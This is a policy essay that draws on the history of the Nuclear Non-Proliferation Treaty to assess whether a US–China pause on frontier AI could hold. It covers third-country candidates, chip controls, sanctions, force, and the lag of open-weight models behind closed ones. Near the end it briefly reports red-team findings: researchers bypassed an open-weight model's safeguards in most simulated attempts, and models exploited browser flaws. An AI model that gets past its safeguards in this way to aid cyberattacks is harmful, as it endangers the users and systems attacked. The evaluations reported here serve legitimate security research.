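Ireland began calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1950s. The superpowers started drafting one only in the mid-1960s because, as Gibbons (2021) explains, they took longer to decide that widespread proliferation was a risk to them. Until then, each had seen advantages in helping its allies with nuclear weapons. Moscow gave China technical help towards a bomb in the late 1950s. Washington proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and run by mixed crews from several NATO countries.

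Soviet officials would not accept a treaty that allowed the fleet, because West Germany would have helped run it. The United States gave up the plan, and in late 1966 the two governments agreed on wording that banned nuclear powers from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control of them. American weapons could stay in Europe as long as Americans kept custody of them. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, counts this settlement as a success. It contrasts the case with Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each side let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, which the Soviet Union rejected two weeks later. By 1966 both governments wanted to keep West Germany from having its own bomb, and they mainly had to find wording that fitted what NATO was already doing.

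In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The other governments there had to respond to a text that the two rivals had already agreed on, but they won some changes.

### What outside states got, and why India refused

Five states tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them keep their weapons but bars them from helping anyone else get them. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

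In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to help others develop it if they can. All members also promise in Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The superpowers had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble of their 1967 drafts. Mexico and other states outside the two alliances got it into the treaty's main text, but without a deadline.

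Outside states also got the treaty's first term limited to 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for further promises of disarmament, so they could not bargain over renewal again.

India took part in the Geneva talks on the treaty but refused to sign it. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty let China keep its weapons, barred India from ever having any, and set no deadline for disarmament. India had also looked for protection, and in June 1968 the UN Security Council declared in a resolution that its nuclear-armed members would have to act immediately if anyone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons, or threatened to. But any permanent member of the Council can veto action, and the government in Beijing took over China's permanent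 seat in 1971.

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export controls. In 2008, however, the United States signed a civil nuclear trade agreement that gave India much of what Article IV offers to members of the treaty, although India still had not joined and kept its weapons.

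### Why two rivals would enforce the same rule

Scholars usually explain the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for benefits, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced an unequal rule on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that neither explanation is enough on its own.

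A superpower that threatens an ally may damage the alliance, and one that cuts off trade loses business, so the two could coerce only a few states. A purely voluntary bargain would fail because a few governments want nuclear weapons whatever anyone else does. If they got them, their neighbours would reconsider going without. Suppose the superpowers can stop ten states. If eight want the bomb, they can stop all eight, and the other governments can safely go without it. If thirty want it, at least twenty get it, and states that would have complied willingly begin to seek it too.

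The superpowers also had to work together, since a state refused help by one could ask the other. In 1965, an American government committee chaired by Roswell Gilpatric recognised that the United States could stop proliferation only with Soviet cooperation. Coe explains why in a set of reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019). Either superpower could have armed only its friends, but the other would have done the same. Kennedy, for instance, worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons. The new arsenals would have roughly cancelled out, and both superpowers would have lost influence over allies that no longer needed their protection. France and China had both become harder to manage as they built their own weapons.

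To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They found that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed nuclear weapons for every other state, including some that had never started a programme but seemed capable of one or interested in one. They also document that both superpowers pressed states to accept the treaty and withheld help from those that wanted weapons. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. These data are more direct evidence that the superpowers colluded than that the regime reduced proliferation, because the size of any reduction depends on how many states would otherwise have built a bomb.

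Leopoldo Nuti, a historian at Roma Tre University, accepts that the superpowers colluded but argues in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that trouble with France and China was a lesser cause. In his account, once the Soviet Union could devastate the United States in return, both had to avoid a war in Europe, and so had to settle the question of German nuclear weapons. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that Indian or Pakistani weapons would cause no serious international tension. West Germany had signed the treaty by the time India tested a nuclear device. Moscow did not criticise the test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China.

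The United States also opposed every new nuclear arsenal without pressing equally hard against each one. It opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme but wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said at the time that the United States still objected to the programme but "will now set that aside for the time being".

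The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives a third explanation, that China's test in 1964 convinced American officials that one new nuclear state would lead to many. Coe replies that Kennedy had begun tightening policy in 1961, after the French test. He also points out that the United States stopped most other states from getting the bomb even after China, Israel and India had it, which suggests that a new nuclear state does less to make others follow than officials feared.

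These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If Nuti is right, two rivals will enforce a rule more strictly against a country they both fear than against others. No country today worries both Washington and Beijing the way West Germany worried both superpowers. A frontier AI project in Japan would alarm China much more than the United States, and one in Russia would alarm the United States much more than China, so each power might tolerate its friend's project. Coe and Vaynman would expect the two powers to learn eventually that this makes both worse off. But the superpowers took about twenty years to learn that about nuclear weapons, and under Gan's formulas a third country would catch up perhaps two years into a pause.

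### Different terms for different states

The superpowers did not treat all other countries alike. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) explains why treating countries differently can be the most efficient way to limit the spread of a weapon.

Verdier models pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. The superpowers offer each state a reward for giving up nuclear weapons and threaten a penalty if it refuses. A state will join if

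a ≥ z − c − d

- a is the reward for joining.
- z is the intensity of the rivalry, which also measures what a state gives up by not arming.
- c is the cost of building the weapons.
- d is the penalty for staying out.

The condition for joining is the same whether or not the rival arms. If the rival disarms, a state gets z − c − d by staying out and arming, and a by joining. If the rival arms, those payoffs are −c − d and a − z. In both cases, joining is at least as good when a is at least z − c − d. With c = 2 and d = 1, a state with a rivalry of z = 5 needs a reward of a = 2 to join. If the superpowers raise the penalty d to 3, it needs no reward.

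A single treaty is cheap to negotiate, but every member gets the reward that its most reluctant member needs. With separate deals, each state gets only what it needs, but the superpowers have to negotiate every time. Take seven states with rivalries from 4 to 10, and keep c = 2 and d = 1. Suppose that each negotiation costs 2.5 and that the superpowers value one state's disarmament at 8. If the cost of carrying out penalties is left aside, their best plan is:

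| Intensity of rivalry | Reward needed | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1, 2 and 3 | The treaty alone, with a reward of 3 for each |
| 7 and 8 | 4 and 5 | The treaty and a separate deal for each |
| 9 and 10 | 6 and 7 | No deal, and the penalty |

The superpowers give up 25.5 in total to bring in the five members. They would give up 27.5 with either five separate deals or one treaty generous enough for all five. They would have to give up 8.5 to bring in the sixth state, which is more than its disarmament is worth to them.

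Penalties for staying out can bring in members that need closer policing afterwards. Suppose that inspectors miss half of all cheating, and that a member caught cheating loses its reward and also pays a fine. A state with a rivalry of 8 that gets the minimum reward of 5 will comply only if the fine is at least 7. If the superpowers raise the penalty for staying out from 1 to 3, they can cut the reward to 3, but the fine must then rise to 9 because a state caught cheating loses a smaller reward.

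Mexico, Senegal and Morocco were in little danger from their neighbours and ratified the NPT quickly. Sweden had more to give up by joining. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden could build nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily", but he hoped that an agreement between the great powers would spare him the decision. The United States had to deal with South Korea separately in the 1970s, when South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction, promised to keep its forces in the country, and got the purchase cancelled. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT.

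Verdier tested the theory using data on when up to 157 countries ratified the treaty. In a given year, a country with a long-running rivalry was 41% less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A country that a superpower had promised to defend was 71% more likely to ratify. American aid made little difference. Verdier also found no sign that countries joined because many others already had, which counts against hopes that membership of such a treaty will grow by itself.

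The results on rivalry and protection appear only after Verdier controls for membership of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members had an American guarantee but were slow to ratify the NPT, which he cannot readily explain. His data also show only which countries joined the NPT, not whether they complied. Iraq had already joined when it began a weapons programme that employed 7,000 people and stayed secret for most of a decade.

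Denying other countries nuclear weapons also requires suppliers to cooperate. After India's test, the exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a list of equipment to control. They then fell out, with France, West Germany and others willing to build plants that could make material for bombs, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. Gheorghe (*International Security*, 2019) describes competition between suppliers as an especially dangerous route to proliferation by the 1970s. Verdier finds that the rate of ratification halved between 1977 and 1991. Other events in those years could have contributed, but Brazil and Argentina did begin weapons programmes in that period.

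The United States and China could apply the same method to AI. They could offer the use of their best models to every state that agreed not to train its own, and add chips or defence promises for the few that needed more. However, Mexico hardly wanted the weapon it gave up, whereas a country that joined an AI agreement would give up an industry that it might expect to make it richer. It could therefore lose a lot by complying, even if it had no rival. More states would then need separate deals or threats, and Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that two powers cannot manage many of those.

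### Would restraint by the leaders persuade others?

Many non-nuclear states treat Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits its parties to pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations, as a condition of their not acquiring nuclear weapons. If those states mean it, the nuclear powers should find it easier to stop proliferation when they reduce their own arsenals.

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested whether the size of the American nuclear stockpile affected proliferation between 1945 and 2011. In that time the stockpile grew from a handful of bombs to a peak of about 31,000 warheads in 1967, then fell to about 5,000. Kroenig found no evidence that its size was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether countries gave others sensitive nuclear help, or how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security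 Council. He argues that governments decide these matters for their own security, economic and political reasons.

One difficulty with this result is that American cuts could reassure some states and frighten others, and the two effects could cancel out in the data. Senator Jon Kyl and Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, argued during Barack Obama's presidency that American weapons prevent proliferation because allies under their protection don't need their own.

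People who favour cuts also tend to make a more modest claim than the one Kroenig mainly tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, quotes the analyst David Shorr, who did not expect cuts to change minds in Iran or North Korea but did expect them to help the United States persuade other countries to put pressure on those two. Similarly, a bipartisan commission appointed by the US Congress thought that American cuts alone would do nothing to restrain North Korea or Iran, but that some other countries might not support efforts against proliferation if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps. Kroenig's finding on Security Council votes counts against this claim, but not decisively, because the Council has only 15 members at a time and much of the pressure on Iran came from banks and oil buyers.

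The American arsenal may also be the wrong one to measure. A government deciding whether to build a bomb probably cares more about its neighbour's weapons, as Verdier's results on rivalry suggest. Kuhnheim (2017), in *Country Nuclear Arsenal Size Linked to Nonproliferation*, therefore designed a test that adds the Russian, Chinese and Pakistani arsenals, separately and together. The test leaves out India's arsenal, which Pakistan watches most closely.

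A pause in frontier AI would be a greater act of restraint than any in Kroenig's data. Even after the cuts, the United States had far more warheads than any newcomer could hope to build, so no state came close to overtaking it by ignoring its example. If the United States and China paused frontier AI, their example would be more convincing, but other countries would also have a much better chance of catching up. The nuclear record gives no reason to expect that the example alone would hold them back.

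### When the enforcers fall out

Today's great powers no longer work together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 Quincy Institute paper by Petrovics, describes Russia and China as former partners that now obstruct this work. Russia once supported UN sanctions on North Korea and helped negotiate the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It now relies on weapons from both countries for its war in Ukraine and opposes American efforts to pressure them. China has called for relief from the sanctions on North Korea since 2018 and has become one of the largest buyers of Iranian oil. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement at the NPT review conference.

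The United States hurt its own efforts against proliferation by leaving the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. According to Bell (2023), those efforts had succeeded because of American power and because agreement among American politicians made the country's long-term promises credible. The Iran agreement lacked that support at home, and a new president abandoned what his predecessor had negotiated. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

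Enforcement had weakened well before this. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and China kept the Security Council from acting until the first North Korean nuclear test in 2006. Ford recounts in the *Fletcher Forum* that officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk to avoid taking a position on whether the country was still a member.

Petrovics warns that American allies may now want their own nuclear weapons. Support for building them has grown in South Korea and Japan. Poland and Germany have asked for American nuclear weapons on their territory, and France has offered to extend its nuclear protection to other European countries. Petrovics argues that Russia and China should want to cooperate again, since new arsenals would appear next to them. This argument resembles Coe and Vaynman's reasoning about the 1960s and may be right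 about the two countries' long-term interests, but Russia currently needs weapons from North Korea.

A US–China denial agreement on AI would face the same problem. China has promised open-source AI to the members of WAICO, and American companies want to sell chips in the Gulf. If either power needed one of those countries badly enough, in a war or a trade dispute, it would have a strong reason to stop enforcing the rule there.

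## Which states could build frontier AI outside an agreement, and what could stop them

If the United States and China stopped developing frontier AI, other countries would be safer only as long as no one else developed it instead. How much harm one holdout could do depends on the kind of danger AI poses. Whether a country would hold out depends on what it would gain by staying out, whether it could build frontier AI, and what the two powers could do to stop it.

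### When safety depends on the least careful developer

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats AI safety as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Companies and governments tend to underinvest in safety because they bear the full burden of their own precautions, share the benefit with everyone, and can free-ride on the precautions of others. But a few powerful states may gain so much from a public good that they supply it regardless of what others do. The economist Mancur Olson called such states a "privileged group". If the United States and China are such a group, they could make everyone safer by themselves, even if other states free-ride.

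That works for some public goods but not for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for how separate efforts combine. Suppose two powers take care at level 9 out of 10 and a third country at level 2:

| Rule | What everyone gets | At first | After the two powers rise to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The total of all efforts | 20 | 22 |
| Best shot | The largest effort | 9 | 10 |
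| Weakest link | The smallest effort | 2 | 2 |

Research on how to control AI depends mostly on the most successful project, because everyone could use one published solution. But if any single developer could cause a disaster, preventing it depends mostly on the least careful developer.

The risk of catastrophe depends on the number of developers as well as on how careful the least careful one is. If the US, China and a third developer each carry an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If the US and China stop, the chance falls to 10%. But if the third developer is careless and carries a 30% risk, the total falls only from 43% to 30% when the other two stop, so the US and China would have given up their AI programmes to remove less than a third of the risk.

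Hirshleifer's main finding, that people are less tempted to free-ride under the weakest-link rule, sounds encouraging. For example, a family that neglects its stretch of a village sea wall floods its own house as well as its neighbors'. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed the finding experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

A government would behave like that family only if it believed in the danger and had nothing to gain by ignoring it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore puts nuclear non-proliferation in a separate category, "mutual restraint", in which countries must refrain from something they may want to do. AI Impacts (2016) applies his categories to AI. Under a pause, one country's carelessness could harm everyone, as in a weakest-link problem, but that country might also expect to gain the world's most valuable industry.

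Some countries are weak links because they can't cooperate, even though they want to. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help. Raising the money was difficult even though the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the cost. A country with large data centres and no agency able to inspect them would need similar help.

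### Why staying out can pay

If two countries limit their AI development, a third has more to gain from building frontier AI. Customers could buy better models there, and researchers could do work there that had become illegal at home. Economists call it leakage when an activity moves elsewhere instead of stopping. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, adds that companies outside an agreement could undercut those that pay for compliance. Companies in undecided countries would then lobby their governments not to join.

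Barrett's best-known model explains why agreements that nobody can enforce tend to stay small. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a worked example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is

ωQ − cq²/2

where q is the country's own cut in pollution, Q is the total cut by all ten, ω (omega) is what a country gains from each unit of Q, and c sets how fast its costs rise. A country acting alone cuts ω/c. Each member of a coalition of k countries takes the other members' benefits into account and cuts k times as much. With ω = 10 and c = 0.25, the payoffs are:

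| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

When two countries form an agreement, they gain 200 each and every outsider gains 800. A third country does equally well in or out, at 4,600. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. In general, a member of a coalition of k countries is better off staying than leaving by

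(ω²/2c)(k − 1)(3 − k)

In a model with ten countries, any member of a coalition larger than three would gain by leaving, whatever the benefits and costs of contributing. A three-country agreement achieves only about 12% of what all ten could have gained together.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that in some other versions of the problem even three countries can be too many. In others, 200 can cooperate, but generally only when there is little to gain. Cooperation is difficult because members have to stop cooperating themselves to punish a deserter. This hurts them as well, and in a large group it hurts them too much for the threat to be believable. The United States and China could threaten to end their pause if India kept training larger models, but carrying out the threat would restart the race they wanted to avoid.

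Barrett's small number does not always hold, since Karp and Simon (2012) identify conditions under which a coalition can be large even when the gains are large. The countries in his example are also identical, whereas the United States and China could hurt most outsiders much more than those outsiders could hurt them. The model is therefore a poor guide to how many states would join an AI agreement, but it explains well why a treaty that benefits everyone may still have to penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, does this with trade sanctions against non-members, and nearly every country has joined. Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no similar sanctions.

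### The candidates

A state outside the agreement can undermine a pause by paying for its own frontier programme or by hosting companies that move there to avoid the rules. Both require land, electricity and permission to import chips, but a state running its own programme also needs researchers and a developer it controls.

The Gulf states are the most likely hosts for frontier AI built outside an agreement. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase would hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Together, the chips would have roughly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI's incomplete database recorded for all of China in October 2025. G42, which the Emirati government effectively controls, owns the site, but American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle would run the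 AI systems there.

Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to American companies operating there. A treaty that limited only activity on American soil would not apply to any of these chips, but one that covered American companies wherever they operate would apply to about 80% of them. The remaining 100,000 a year would go to G42. That is enough for a serious programme, though the US government expects the right to inspect the chips.

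Saudi Arabia has fewer chips on order than the UAE but wants more control. HUMAIN, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, would run its own Nvidia data centres and train national models in them. It started with an order for 18,000 GB300s and hopes to handle 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030. Both countries depend on American export licences. In November 2025 the US government approved up to 35,000 of these chips each for the UAE's G42 and for HUMAIN. Both countries have plenty of money but few AI researchers of their own, although the UAE has founded an AI university and released several models.

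Six other countries have more of the necessary talent or industry. The figures below come from announcements in 2024 and 2025, and most of these countries have probably added capacity since:

| | Money and computing | People and companies |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a Paris developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 | Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Britain | Its main public AI computer has about 5,400 Nvidia chips | Google DeepMind is in London but has an American owner |
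| South Korea | Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips in October 2025 | Samsung and SK Hynix make memory for AI chips |
| Japan | The government planned ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030 | Strong in chip-making tools and materials |
| India | A $1.25 billion national programme, with about 38,000 chips by 2025 | Very many engineers, though many leading researchers work abroad |
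| Israel | A national AI supercomputer costing about $140 million | Many chip designers, some of them at Nvidia |

Of the six states, South Korea has the most complete set of assets for building frontier AI, and France has the clearest national developer. All six rely on American-designed processors, and their electronics industries use minerals that China refines. A state that the United States cuts off can now hope to buy Chinese chips instead. It would lose that alternative if the United States and China acted together, just as a state that wanted nuclear weapons in the late 1960s could no longer turn from one superpower to the other.

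Under Gan's assumptions, a country a year behind would need only about 1% of the leader's compute to reach a paused frontier. In October 2025 that was about 11,000 H100s, and several of these countries have or have ordered more than that. Passing the frontier would take far more compute, probably more than any of them would pay for alone. A partnership like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose would be better placed to do it, for example if it combined a French developer, Korean memory and Gulf money.

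No government on this list currently appears to be planning to race ahead during a US–China pause, and most of their AI spending is meant to reduce dependence or attract investment. That could change if the US and China stopped and another country had a realistic chance of taking the lead.

### Chips and the countries that make them

Withholding chips is the most promising way to stop a third country, because so few companies can make them. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American companies design most AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominate production of the specialised memory. China is trying to reproduce each step, but its progress is slow.

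The United States can block Nvidia's sales to a country on its own. To keep that country from buying chips elsewhere or building its own chip industry, it needs cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which takes time to secure. The United States restricted sales of chip-making tools to China in October 2022, and comparable rules took effect in Japan in July 2023 and in the Netherlands that September.

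Those were friendly governments acting against a country that worried them, and they would find it harder to act against each other. South Korea and Japan are suppliers that might also build frontier AI, and goods normally move freely between France and the Netherlands because both are in the EU.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require every member to control sales of AI chips, presuming approval for sales to other members and refusal for sales to anyone else. Non-members would also need authorisation to buy many ordinary advanced chips. Even members would find chip-making tools harder to get than chips, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to consent to each sale of these tools. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip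 clusters.

Taiwan is an awkward case because Beijing does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its approach to nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would not require Taiwan's signature on the treaty, but Taiwan would still have to agree to give up sales.

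Cutting off chip sales also works slowly. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country that could not replace them would eventually fall behind. But if a newcomer needs about two years to reach a paused frontier, the chips it bought before the ban may last long enough. To prevent this, the United States and China would have to start restricting sales well before the pause, when other countries had done nothing to justify it.

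### Pax Silica is built to supply chips

Most of the governments whose help the US and China would need already belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. In June 2026, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported that the group had 24 members and named 21, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The article named the EU as a member but did not name Taiwan or France.

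The group has the right members for controlling chips, but it exists to give partners reliable access to chips, minerals and energy. One of its new projects speeds up shipments of AI goods through Panama. At the June meeting, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, summed it up as the idea that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction".

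Members might still find Pax Silica useful for restricting chips, because it gives their officials practice in tracing shipments and checking buyers. But Britain, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the UAE, six of the eight candidates above, were listed as members. Washington would be asking them to deny chips to one another, or to themselves. It would also be asking them to do this for an agreement with China, whose influence over the supply chain many of them joined the group to reduce.

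### Researchers

Governments can stop chips at a border more easily than they can stop people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier work. If a few dozen of those critical staff moved to Riyadh or Paris, they could save a new AI program there years of work.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft treaty would forbid members from helping banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Officials could also monitor where researchers worked. The team wants people who move to a non-member state to know that they still risk arrest. The treaty would also pay former AI developers to work on safer research, making them more expensive to recruit.

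The United States and China could each apply these rules to their own citizens and companies, but neither has authority over an Indian researcher who trained in Paris and works in Bangalore. A host government could also refuse to hand over anyone it wanted to keep. China would probably find it easier than the United States to stop its researchers from leaving, so Beijing might doubt that the rules bound both sides equally.

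### Rewards and sanctions

The United States and China could offer other countries something in return for staying behind the frontier. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes supervised use of members' computing clusters, technical help, and lower costs for poorer countries. The two powers could pay for most of this, but the recipients would have to accept the terms. The most reluctant states would demand the most, as in Verdier's model of the NPT.

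The United States can withhold access to its models without anyone else's consent, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. A cutoff hurts companies that rely on American models, but it also gives their governments a reason to build their own. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, had already warned that even close allies were calling for computing capacity outside American control, and recommended useful AI applications to reduce that demand. For a cutoff to work, China would have to withhold its models too, and neither country can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

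Trade sanctions could be stronger. Most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. The two could ban imports of AI services from non-members without other countries' consent, and a newcomer would then lose two of the largest markets for its AI. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which a country wants to join if it expects enough others to. Having two very large economies as members would help create that expectation.

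Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat is more believable against Israel than against India or the EU. A country can get around wider sanctions by trading with countries that haven't joined them. According to the draft's notes, sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and North Korea had much less to offer its trading partners than a country with frontier AI would.

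### Force

The draft treaty would let members take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against anyone who appeared to be building superintelligence, including countries that never signed. Members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. They would also have to explain the attack publicly, stop once the danger was over, and take no territory. Other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression.

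A non-member would not have agreed to this. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model counts as one. The United States and China could veto any Security Council resolution against them, but other countries could still consider their attack unlawful.

The United States and China could each destroy a data centre almost anywhere without military help, although some operations would need other countries' bases or airspace. But Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The United States has promised to defend Japan and South Korea, and its forces use bases in the Gulf. If either power threatened any of these countries, Washington would have to risk a nuclear war, turn on an ally, or stand aside while China made the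 threat.

A threat of force would be most believable against a weak state with a few large data centres and no powerful allies, but no country likely to build frontier AI fits that description. The best tool the United States and China have against the likely builders is control of chips, which they can't maintain for long without help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

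## How fast AI capability spreads beyond the leaders

Chip controls can hold a third country back only while frontier AI requires a very large number of chips and the country can't get the same abilities another way. Both conditions weaken over time. Developers learn to train a model of a given quality with less compute, and people can download an open-weight model instead of training their own. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

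### How far behind open-weight models are

The three-month figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, he took the day its developer published the weights and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, and by then the lag had grown to 93 days. Earlier releases show no steady trend:

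| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 175 |

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 on the group's own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete.

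The real lag is probably longer, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out. Open-weight models can also do better on tests than at work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

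In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the index's scores come from only a few tests.

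Mantell and Stewart's figure differs from Raschka's partly because they count back from October. GLM-5.3 was already available by 17 September, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of it. Counted from its release, the lag would be at least a month shorter. That would be close to the five months that Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, give in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compare GLM-5.3 with their company's Claude Mythos Preview, which they call the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores broadly support the comparison.

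The measured lag also depends on the type of test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight developers seem to be catching up in cyber capabilities.

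A lag of a few months gives defenders that long to prepare. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It worked out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated attempts.

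### The best model from outside the two powers

Kimi, GLM and Ergo all come from China or the United States. An agreement between the two countries could bind the developers directly, so the two governments could stop most of this spread. Models that people had already downloaded would stay in use, but other countries would need their own developers to get more capable ones.

Mistral, in Paris, is the leading AI developer outside the US and China. Its Large 4 model scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's main index in October, the best result for any model from outside the two countries, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Open-weight models from four Chinese companies, including Moonshot, scored higher.

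Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. Raschka's 95-day lag would put that model level with the closed models of late April. If Kimi K3 was the Moonshot model that beat Large 4, then as a rough estimate, Large 4 was more than five months behind the closed models when it appeared. The gap may be smaller in programming, where Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model.

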